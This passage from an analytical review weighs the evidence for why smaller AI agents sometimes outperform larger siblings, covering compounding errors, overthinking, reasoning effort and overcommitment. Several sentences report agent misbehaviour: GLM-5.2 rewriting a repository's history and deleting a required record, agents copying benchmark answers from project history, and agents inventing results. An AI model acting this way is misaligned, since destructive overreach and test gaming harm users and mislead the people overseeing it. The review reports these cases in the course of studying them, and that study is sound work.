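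There is some evidence that self-conditioning also occurs on messier tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured a related effect in six small models. Once the transcript contained a failed tool call and its error message, the models' most likely next action was the identical call on 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the transcript, whatever the error message said.

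Long-form writing shows the same pattern. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that when 15% of a model's earlier statements were wrong, only about half of its later ones were right. Deliberately corrupting the earlier statements also lowered later accuracy, so the difficulty of the topic alone doesn't explain the link.

### Larger and smaller agents with the same training

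Comparisons between agents are most informative when the developer trains every size the same way. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, did this with AgentFounder, a family of agents that research questions on the web. They trained pretrained Qwen3 models further on text about planning and tool use, then fine-tuned them on examples of agents at work. Average accuracy on a set of research benchmarks was 20.4% for the 1B model, 32.7% for the 4B and 48.9% for the 30B.

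The 30B model is a mixture of experts that activates about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the dense 4B model. If size were measured by active parameters, the 30B model's 16-point lead over the 4B model would count as a reversal, which is another reason to compare sizes by total parameters.

AgentFounder could make up to 128 tool calls per task. Its accuracy fell as the number of calls rose, averaging 17.5% on runs with more than 40 calls. Harder questions also take more calls, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

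Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used tighter controls in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which the agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and must produce an itinerary that meets every constraint. They first trained the models on 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model, averaging 9.2 tool calls each, then used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 new requests. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test requests that each model fully satisfied.

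| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Successful examples only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Plus rewards for partial and full success | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Plus rewards for full success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Plus rewards that shift from partial to full success | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The larger model did better when both had the same form of training, but a difference in training could easily reverse the order. The 7B model that learned only from examples scored 19.7%, well below the 1.5B model after reinforcement learning. The choice of practice problems alone could also cause a reversal. A 3B model that practised only on hard requests scored 25.9%, nine points below the 1.5B model that had the same kind of reward but practised on a mixture of easy and hard requests. Wu and colleagues attribute the 3B model's poor result to a lack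 of successes to learn from. Gemini 3 Flash's reported extra month of post-training could likewise have put it ahead of Pro.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared two siblings, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals for them with no human involvement. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting a Haiku or an Opus agent.

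Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents (p = 0.001). When an item sold through Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. Anthropic notes that these price effects may be overestimated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Opus's items were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

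Random assignment makes this one of the cleanest comparisons of siblings on an agent task. The employees barely noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results, so user impressions may be a poor guide to which sibling performs better.

### How often smaller siblings win

These studies cover only a few models, so they can't show how often reversals happen. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate for models that answer questions about images. In *On the Limits of Scale*, they tested 19 models from four families on eight benchmarks. They divided the benchmarks into subtasks, such as organic chemistry or reassembling a jigsaw, and compared every pair of models within a family on each subtask that had at least 20 questions. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the smaller model got at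 least five more questions right than the larger one.

This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in 74.8%, and the rest were ties or narrower wins for the smaller model. Reversals were rarer between the smallest and largest models within each of the three families with more than two sizes, occurring in nine of 666 comparisons, or 1.4%.

Chance probably accounts for some of the 375 cases. Only 133 were statistically significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. Siblings also differed in training data and image-processing components, so size may not have caused the remaining cases. Because the models answered single questions without tools, the rate of such cases on long agent tasks could be quite different.

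Even so, a low rate produces plenty of reversals across enough results, so someone who searches many tables for a smaller model that wins should expect to find one. If each of 16 benchmarks in a table independently had a 3.6% chance of favouring the smaller sibling, the chance of at least one reversal would be 44%. The true figure for whole benchmarks is probably lower, since Saxena and colleagues found that overall scores rise more steadily with size than scores on subtasks.

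### The condition for a reversal

The formula for success over N steps also shows what it would take for a more accurate model to lose. Let the smaller model have step accuracy p_small and take N_small steps, and define p_large and N_large in the same way. The larger model is less likely to finish when

p_large^N_large < p_small^N_small

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(p_large), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

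N_large / N_small > ln(p_small) / ln(p_large)

The right-hand side is the larger model's horizon divided by the smaller model's. A larger model with twice the horizon therefore loses its advantage if it takes more than twice as many steps as the smaller one.

For example, a smaller model with a step accuracy of 0.99 that takes 40 steps succeeds 67% of the time. A larger model with a step accuracy of 0.995 makes half as many errors per step, but if it takes 120 steps, it succeeds only 55% of the time. The two would break even if the larger model took about twice as many steps as the smaller one, or 80.

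The break-even ratio is lower for siblings that are close in ability. If their step accuracies are 0.99 and 0.991, the larger model falls behind once it takes about 11% more steps. But if it took 45 steps and the smaller model took 40, it would trail by only about 0.3 percentage points, too little for any ordinary benchmark to detect. The gap would be measurable only if the larger model took a much longer path or a much less accurate one.

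The gap also depends on task length. Suppose step accuracy stays at 0.99 for the smaller model and 0.995 for the larger, and the larger model always takes three times as many steps. If the smaller model needs four steps, it scores 96% and the larger model scores 94%. If it needs 40, the scores are 67% and 55%, and if it needs 400, both are below 2%. A reversal caused by longer paths should therefore be largest on tasks of intermediate length, where neither model nearly always succeeds or fails.

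The recorded cases don't show this pattern. Ministral-3 14B trailed the 8B model by the widest margin on single tool calls, and neither Inkling Small nor Gemini 3 Flash led on the longest software tasks. If two models take the same number of steps, the larger can lose only if it is less accurate per step, which is the more likely explanation for Ministral.

A larger model might take more steps because it plans more, checks more or attempts a more ambitious solution. Errors also lengthen a run, so you can't tell from the step count alone why a run was long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent actually takes, and says repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. In one run it describes, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting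 for a reply, so those turns resulted from the failure rather than causing it.

Extra steps can also prevent or correct mistakes. In the example above, the larger model, at 120 steps, would match the smaller one if its checks caught and repaired about a third of its errors and the smaller model repaired none. Over-planning is a convincing explanation only if the extra steps introduce more mistakes than they prevent or correct.

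**Correlated errors.** A model's accuracy on isolated steps may overstate its accuracy late in a run. Suppose a larger model has a step accuracy of 0.995 for the first 20 steps of a 40-step task and 0.98 for the rest. It finishes 60% of the time, compared with 67% for a smaller model that stays at 0.99 throughout. Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier ones, can cause such a decline, but it affects the outcome only if the model can still complete the task after a first mistake.

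Models sometimes fail to correct errors on their own. Serval altered one of Qwen3-8B's answers so that its count of records was too high by ten, and the model kept the wrong count in all 20 runs. When Serval put the true count before each new message, the model returned to it within two steps in every run. Wang and colleagues found something similar in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. For this to explain why a smaller model beats a larger one, the larger model would have to be worse at correcting itself, which neither result shows.

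A model that writes more at each step fills its context window sooner, which can cause it to lose information. With a 128,000-token window, a model that adds 1,000 tokens per step can take 128 steps before compaction becomes necessary, while one that adds 3,000 can take only 42. The wordier model could then lose a fact that its sibling still has in its context, even if it was more accurate until that point. The added text can also cause errors before the window is full. In Serval's experiment, Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 20 runs of 400 steps, but when a block of irrelevant text came before each record, it miscounted in every run. If a larger model loses because its window fills up, giving both models a bigger window should shrink or remove the gap.

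## Over-planning and excess reasoning

Teo blamed the premium invoice system's failures on too much deliberation, and people often give similar explanations when a large model loses to a smaller one. For overthinking to explain a reversal, extra thinking has to lower an agent's chance of success, and the larger model has to do more of it than the smaller one. There is now plenty of evidence on whether extra thinking hurts, but much less on whether larger models are more prone to it.

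### How planning can make an agent fail

An agent repairing a program can run a function to see what it returns, or it can reason about what the function probably returns. Reasoning saves a step, but the rest of the plan then depends on a guess. Thinking for longer can improve the guess, but it does harm when it replaces the check. If a plan rests on five unchecked guesses, each with a 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time. If the agent instead checks them with five tool calls, each with a 1% chance of failing, all five calls succeed 95% of the time.

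Planning can also use up the steps an agent is allowed. One purchasing task in AgentFloor, the benchmark of tool use by small models, takes about eight tool calls and allows ten steps, so an agent that wastes three cannot finish. When Karmakar and Chatterjee doubled the step limit, GPT-5 passed this task in four of nine runs instead of one. The extra steps made no difference on the other nine tasks in the two hardest tiers, because GPT-5 gave up or stopped before it needed them.

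The context window is another such limit. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, all 65 runs that filled the window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, whose window was shorter than the other models'.

### Measuring overthinking in coding agents

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, made the first systematic measurement of overthinking in agents. They define it as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in a single harness, OpenHands, and collected about 4,000 trajectories. (Their abstract gives 4,018 and their results section 3,908.)

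"The Danger of Overthinking" identifies three patterns of overthinking in AI agents. In analysis paralysis, the agent writes ever more elaborate plans and hardly acts on them. In rogue actions, it responds to an error by issuing several dependent commands at once, without waiting for the result of the first. In premature disengagement, it stops because it has concluded, without checking, that the problem is solved or can't be solved.

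Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the judge, scoring each trajectory from 0 to 10. A low score meant the agent kept interacting with its environment, even if it repeatedly tried the same failed fix. A high score meant the agent relied almost entirely on its own reasoning. The researchers hid each run's outcome from the judge. Four experts also scored 20 trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's.

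Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer issues. Each extra point was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the share of issues solved among models trained to reason before answering, and about 16 among the others. This doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, because a weak model might overthink and also fail for other reasons. The scoring also creates part of the link, because an agent that declares success without applying its fix gets a 10 and is bound to fail the tests.

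Repeated runs of one model are better evidence that overthinking is linked to failure. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of issues at low reasoning effort. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each issue and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%. If the score were unrelated to success, selecting attempts by it would not have changed the solve rate.

Cuadron and colleagues compared 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of two model families, Qwen2.5 and a set of Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In both families, the smaller models overthought more. This contradicts the usual claim about larger models, because if they lost to smaller ones by overthinking in this sense, they should have had higher overthinking scores. The researchers hypothesize that small models understand less of what the environment returns, and so fall back on their own reasoning.

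At high reasoning effort, o1 had a slightly lower average overthinking score than at low effort (2.43 compared with 2.77) and solved more issues (29.1%). The difference in scores is about 14%, though the paper's text gives it as 35%. Changing the interface had a much larger effect. When o1 could return tool calls in a dedicated format instead of writing them as ordinary text, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and it solved 47.7% of issues. Some of the apparent overthinking probably came from a poor fit between the model and the harness.

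### Reasoning and planning in AgentFloor

AgentFloor contains one case where excess reasoning does seem to have reversed the ranking of two siblings. Karmakar and Chatterjee turned reasoning off in three Qwen3 models and looked at tasks that need two chained tool calls. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, and its last column is the original score plus the measured change.

| Model | Reasoning on | Change | Reasoning off |
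|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64 | −9 | 55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 84 | −12 | 72 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72 | +12 | 84 |

The 14B model beats the 32B by 12 points with reasoning on but loses by 12 with it off, when scores rise steadily with size. Karmakar and Chatterjee infer from the trajectories that the 14B model needed reasoning to find the right chain, while the 32B could produce it without reasoning. Reasoning mostly used up the 32B's output allowance, and the model then stopped early more often.

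The over-planning explanation predicts this pattern, but the result is small. If repeated runs of the same wording usually agree, as they seem to in this benchmark, 12 points amounts to three wordings out of 25. The tasks are also short, and turning reasoning off barely changed the scores on the other tool-using tiers, including the one with the longest tasks.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also tried a prompt that told models to plan, then act, then submit an answer. They expected it to stop agents from quitting early, but it hurt all four models they tested. Gemma 4 26B lost 5 points, Qwen3 32B (with reasoning off) lost 6, the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano lost 14 and Ministral-3 8B lost 33. Ministral often followed an instruction not to call tools during the planning phase, then wrote an answer in prose and never started the work. The two largest models lost the least.

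GPT-5's failures look more like over-planning by a large model. On the hardest tier, it planned without acting in 24% of its 45 runs, and in 39% it gave up after making at least two successful tool calls. On the same tasks, Gemma 4 26B never planned without acting, but it ran out of steps in 41% of runs and called tools that don't exist in 36%.

These labels are weaker evidence about planning than their names suggest. Karmakar and Chatterjee counted a failed run as "planning without acting" if it made at most one tool call, so an agent that gave up immediately could be counted the same way as one that wrote a long plan. GPT-5 and Gemma also come from different companies, and GPT-5 still did better on this tier.

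### Longer answers to single questions

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) makes the most direct claim that verbosity causes large models to do worse than small ones. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 questions in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the questions (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion, by a mean of 28.4 points.

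Hakim then gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models and asked for short answers, for example under 50 words for a mathematics problem. The large models' median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40% to 67%. The small models' accuracy fell by about 3 points. Their overall lead shrank from 44 points to 15, and the large models overtook them on two of the five benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small models went from 13 points ahead to 8 points behind. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, they went from 27 points ahead to 16 points behind. Short answers did not help on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

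The experiment shows that a prompt can change which model wins, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Hakim chose questions on which large models had done badly under one particular prompt, so almost any new prompt would likely raise some of those scores. The study did not include a different prompt that left length alone for comparison. The two reversals rest on only 24 questions, and the "large" group in this part of the study included a 32-billion-parameter model, well below the original cut-off. None of the questions involved tools, so the study doesn't show whether shorter reasoning would help an agent.

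*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* varied the length of reasoning within the same model. One task describes an apple and an orange, adds a riddle about the probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect without extended reasoning but fell to between 85% and 90% as the researchers asked it to think for longer. The model tended to return to the irrelevant numbers even after considering the simple answer.

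In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress and less to hours of study, the best predictor. Giving it a few solved examples largely corrected this.

The researchers also let models choose how long to reason, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On counting questions with five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's shortest answers were right 70% of the time and its longest 30%. That decline did not appear when the researchers set the reasoning budget. A long answer may therefore be a sign that the model was already confused, in which case cutting it short would not have helped. On logic puzzles with many clues, the decline was likewise clearer when models chose their own length. In the longest attempts, the models kept testing new possibilities and expressed doubt about deductions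 they had already made.

The study also tested whether tasks that are harder for larger models are also harder for models that reason longer. It reran tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse, and found that performance declined little as reasoning got longer.

### Reasoning effort in agents

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher reasoning effort in agents across 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract's description of higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" overstates the result because the 21 include ties.

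The comparison was also narrow. It covered four models, three of them from Anthropic, and for those three it compared no extended reasoning with a "high" effort budget of 4,096 tokens. It is better evidence that a modest amount of reasoning often makes no difference than that a lot of reasoning does harm. In the same project's logs, agents that explicitly verified their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Stronger runs may have had more to verify, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra checking is mostly a burden.

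Results for models released in 2026 are more favourable to high effort, up to a point. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 on four agent benchmarks in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* The model's average success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, but the maximum setting gave no measurable further gain.

Zeng and colleagues also removed reasoning while the agent was working. At each turn, a judging model marked passages that repeated known information or added nothing, and the agent chose its next action without them. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting the marked passages removed 41% of the reasoning and barely changed the share of tasks solved, from 89.0% to 89.5%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered it to 73.0%. On MCP-Atlas, the test of workflows across several tools, deleting the marked 46% lowered the score from 65.0% to 62.3%, and deleting everything lowered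 it to 56.0%.

Performance stayed about the same after the judge cut the excess reasoning. Scores should have risen if that excess were a major cause of failure. However, the judge could only remove repetition and padding, so it would have left in a well-written plan based on a false assumption.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at several effort settings. Higher effort usually raised the number of tasks solved, but agents also failed some tasks that they had solved with less effort. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Kimi K3 solved seven fewer tasks at maximum effort than at high effort. But on a version of SWE-Bench Pro that Sun and colleagues had corrected to stop agents from copying the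 answers, it solved eight more out of 44 at maximum effort.

These changes could easily be noise, since each agent attempted each task only once per setting. Sun and colleagues also found losses in a set of results with four runs per task, but at rates comparable to chance.

Agents do more work at higher effort settings. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, it averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. Much of the additional activity in these models was verification, which increased on both failed and passed tasks. GLM-5.2 passed one software repository cleanup task at lower effort. At maximum effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the test required.

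Turning reasoning off can also lengthen a run. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, because a little reasoning replaced a lot of trial and error.

Other tests from 2026 found larger benefits from effort:

- In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of its five-task episodes at the lowest effort and all of them at the highest. In a harder version it went from 10% to 90%.
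- In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), where agents try to improve how AI models learn, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself rose from 8% to 64%. Of the 19 scores of zero, 12 came from the two lowest effort levels and only two from the two highest.
- In *Argo-Bench*, the GPT-6 and Claude models with an effort setting improved at every step. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max dipped slightly above medium effort, by less than the margin of error.

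*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that higher effort consistently increased the number of tokens agents used but improved only some measures of their work.

### Separating size from effort

We can test whether larger models are more prone to overthinking by comparing siblings at several matched effort settings. Sun and colleagues' results for the GPT-5.6 family on Terminal-Bench come closest to this comparison. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with Luna the lowest tier and Sol the highest.

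| Effort | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 60.7 | 66.3 |
| Low | 49.4 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| Medium | 52.8 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| High | 62.9 | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| Extra-high | 70.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |

At every effort setting, the larger models in this family scored higher than their smaller siblings. If larger models often lost because they reasoned too much, smaller models should have won some of the 30 pairings in which the larger model ran at higher effort, but they won none. Smaller models won eight of the 30 pairings in which they had the higher setting. For example, Luna at extra-high effort beat Terra at medium, 70.8% to 68.5%.

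Higher reasoning effort also narrows the gap between siblings. Sol leads Luna by 27 points at low effort but by only 11 at extra-high, because Luna gains far more from the additional reasoning. A benchmark that runs every model at its highest setting may produce more reversals by chance because the scores are closer together.

The ranking was less consistent on SWE-Bench Pro. At extra-high effort, Luna beat Sol by 84.1% to 77.3% on the original version, where agents could find the correct fix in the project's history. On the corrected version, Sol led by 59.1% to 56.8%, a difference of one task. Both versions counted a successful run as a failure if it cost more than $5, so an expensive model could be penalised for thinking at length even when its solution was right.

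Inkling Small's 4.6-point lead over Inkling, which Vals AI measured at default settings, could easily be due to reasoning effort. When Sun and colleagues tested Inkling on Terminal-Bench, it scored 42.7% with reasoning off, 29.2% at medium effort and 37.1% at maximum. That 13.5-point range is almost three times the gap between the two models, although Vals AI used a different benchmark.

Most of the evidence for overthinking concerns reasoning effort, a setting that users can change. The only evidence that larger siblings overthink more comes from Qwen3 32B on two-call chains and from Hakim's selected questions, while Cuadron and colleagues found the opposite in two model families. Anyone who suspects that a larger model lost because it overthought can rerun it on the same tasks at lower effort. If its score doesn't recover, the cause is probably something else.

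## Ambitious strategies and persistence with a failing plan

Overcommitment is the second common explanation for reversals. Unlike over-planning, which keeps an agent from acting, overcommitment means acting readily on the wrong plan. An agent can overcommit by choosing a more elaborate strategy than the task needs, such as rewriting a whole module to repair one function. It can also overcommit by continuing with a strategy, elaborate or not, despite evidence that it is failing.

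An elaborate strategy can hurt an agent by adding steps, and persisting with a failing plan leaves fewer steps for trying others. Suppose an agent has 60 steps, each approach has a 40% chance of working, and it takes 15 steps to find out whether one works. An agent that moves on promptly can try four approaches and succeeds 87% of the time. One that spends another 15 steps on each failure can try only two and succeeds 64% of the time. But giving up too early can be just as harmful. If a sound approach needs 20 steps to show results, an agent that drops every approach after 15 never succeeds.

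### Ten models on tasks of increasing length

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) makes the most explicit claim that strong models fail because they choose ambitious strategies. The researchers built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four bands by how long a person would need. They ran ten models with downloadable weights three times on each task in each of two harnesses, a plain agent loop and one with an added notepad, and completed 23,392 runs.

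The table gives pass@1 in the plain harness, as a percentage. The last column gives the predicted score for the long band, treating a long task as four short ones in a row, so a model that scores p on short tasks should score p^4 on long ones.

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Predicted, 30–120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93 | 93 | 85 | 80 | 74 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94 | 94 | 82 | 83 | 78 |
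| Kimi K2.5 | 94 | 96 | 79 | 80 | 78 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95 | 90 | 79 | 67 | 81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81 | 60 | 44 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74 | 53 | 63 | 56 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 44 | 37 | 55 | 31 |
| Qwen3 30B | 76 | 48 | 22 | 34 | 33 |
| Mistral Nemo | 54 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability decays faster than it would if errors were independent, citing two cases. Qwen3 30B scored 22% on long tasks, where the formula for independent errors gives 33%, and Mistral Nemo scored 12% on medium tasks, where the formula, now with p^2, gives 29%. The researchers suggest that an agent tends to stay with a wrong hypothesis once it forms one, so one error leads to more.

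The same formula gives different results for most of the other models. On long tasks, eight of the ten did better than predicted, including the three that scored highest on the longest tasks. On medium tasks, six did worse than predicted, two of them by less than two points. The prediction is also rough, because human time is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. Between the shortest and longest bands, average partial credit fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks, but from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks.

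As further evidence that errors lead to more errors, Khanal and colleagues point to runs that ended before the agent finished the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, these rose from 1% of short tasks to 25% of the longest. But the first part of a long task may simply be harder than the first part of a short one.

The models' ranking changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air came first on short tasks and fourth on the longest, and Mistral Small 3.2 rose from eighth to fifth. The paper says that Llama 3.3 70B rose from fifth to third or fourth, but in its results the model ranked seventh on short tasks and sixth on the longest. The margins of error for the models in the middle of the table are 8 to 10 points, so several of these changes could be due to chance.

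None of the changes in rank was between siblings. The study's nearest equivalent to a sibling comparison is Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 30B, which has slightly fewer total parameters and far fewer active ones. The 32B model led in every band, by 5 points on short tasks and 22 on long ones.

The notepad let an agent save observations, which the harness then inserted into every later prompt. It helped no model on the two longer bands. Partial credit fell by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral Small 3.2, and stayed about the same for four models. Khanal and colleagues blame the overhead, since saving notes takes steps and rereading them takes space. Their harness also stopped any run that had used 120,000 input tokens, a limit that longer prompts reach in fewer turns. The losses did not follow model size, since Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, lost the most, while the 229-billion-parameter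 MiniMax M2.5 lost nothing and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo lost 0.06.

### What the meltdown measure detects

Khanal and colleagues use "meltdown" for when an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent results. On the longest tasks, their detector flagged 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3, 13% by MiniMax M2.5, 4% by Kimi K2.5 and almost none by the other models. They call this a paradox because two of the best models had the highest rates. They explain that strong models attempt ambitious strategies with many steps, which sometimes end in meltdown, while weak models follow shallow routines that avoid meltdown but never finish the task.

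The detector looks only at which tools an agent has used in its last five calls. It computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly the calls are spread:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. A run counts as a meltdown if H passes 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Five calls can be divided among tools in only seven ways.

| How the five calls divide among tools | Entropy (bits) | Above 1.711? |
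|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | Yes |

An agent therefore crosses the threshold when it uses at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, writes a fix, runs the tests and reads another file scores 1.92 bits. If its previous five calls were less varied, the detector flags this ordinary work as a meltdown. An agent stuck on one tool scores zero, although Khanal and colleagues describe a spiral as calling the same tool repeatedly with small changes. Exact repetition rarely built up, because the harness stopped any run that made an identical call three times within six steps.

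Nobody has checked the detector against real breakdowns. The paper describes a plan to tune the thresholds on 50 hand-labelled runs, but the table for the detector's precision is empty, and the thresholds were set automatically from 1,590 runs on short tasks. A simpler explanation for the flags is that capable agents use a wider range of tools and work for longer, which gives the detector more chances to fire. Comparing the success rates of flagged and unflagged runs by the same model on the same tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

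Even if every flag marked a true breakdown, the result would not explain a reversal. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 solved at least 80% of the longest tasks, while the six models at the bottom of the table solved 56% or fewer, even though the detector never flagged them on those tasks. Flags also did not rise with size among the strongest models, since Kimi K2.5 is the largest of them.

The paper's other sign of erratic behaviour in strong models is that the top four models' results varied more than twice as much on the two longer bands as on the two shorter ones. The cause is arithmetical, because a pass-or-fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 100% and grows as p falls towards 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% to 83.2%, which alone multiplies the variance by 2.4, close to the reported 2.6.

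### Large agents in the strategy auction

Comparing the plans that siblings make for the same task would give better evidence on elaborate strategies. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected such plans from Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 753 search and coding tasks took human experts from a few seconds to an hour.

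The small models fell further behind as the tasks grew harder. On tasks that took people six seconds or less, the 4B model scored 87% as high as the 32B model on search and 92% as high on coding. On tasks that took people between 12.5 minutes and an hour, it scored only 25% as high on search and 17% as high on coding. If larger models often failed long tasks because they chose overly ambitious strategies, their advantage should have shrunk.

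Alazraki and colleagues then built a system, called SALE, that chooses a model for each task by auction:

1. Each model writes a short plan as its bid.
2. The system estimates the cost of each bid from the model's price and the plan's length. It estimates the value from scores that all four models give the plan and from how varied the plan's wording is.
3. The bid with the lowest cost minus value leads, and any cheaper model may revise its plan after seeing winning and losing plans from similar past tasks.
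4. The final winner carries out its plan.

SALE raised pass@1 from the 32B model's 63.8% to 67.3% on search and from 58.4% to 61.1% on coding, while using the 32B model 52% less. To beat the largest model, the system had to find tasks on which a smaller one does better. On 14% of search tasks and 10% of coding tasks, the 32B model failed and at least one smaller model succeeded. Some of those successes must be luck, since three smaller models each had a try. A fair comparison would give the 32B model three more attempts.

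The paper says that the 32B model over-engineers simple problems, relies on memory instead of using tools, and omits basic checks. It supports this with ten examples, all chosen because the 32B model failed and a smaller one succeeded. Some fit the description well. When asked which oversteering technique the D1NZ racing series is based on, the 32B model planned three searches, including one on vehicle specifications, while the 4B model planned one. When asked how many studio albums Mercedes Sosa published between 2000 and 2009, the 32B model planned to look up her date of death and exclude posthumous releases, while the 8B model planned simply to count the albums.

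Other examples fit this explanation poorly. In one coding task, the 32B model planned to merge sorted lists with a library function, while the 14B model planned to build the merge by hand. The larger model had the simpler plan, and Alazraki and colleagues say its mistake was relying on a library that was not a permitted import. In another task, the 32B model did not handle lists with no duplicates. An explanation that covers both doing too much and doing too little can fit almost any failure.

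Alazraki and colleagues did not count how often each model over-engineered, and they gave no examples of a small model's plan being needlessly elaborate. They also say that the 32B model is better overall. The examples are a reasonable source of hypotheses, which could be tested by swapping the models' plans. If overly ambitious plans hurt the 32B model, it should succeed more often with the 4B model's plan than with its own.

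### Persistence after contrary evidence

Very few experiments compare how readily siblings abandon a failing approach. The most useful is in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026). It tested ten models, including two pairs of siblings from the same generation, on questions about invented people and organisations. Each question had a known answer that no model could have memorised, and came with a small collection of documents to search.

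Xiao and Yu tested persistence directly by inserting ten searches along a dead end into the agent's record, as though it had already made them, and then allowing it 12 more tool calls. For comparison, they inserted ten neutral searches of matching length instead. They counted an agent as having changed course if any later search returned mostly documents on the productive trail.

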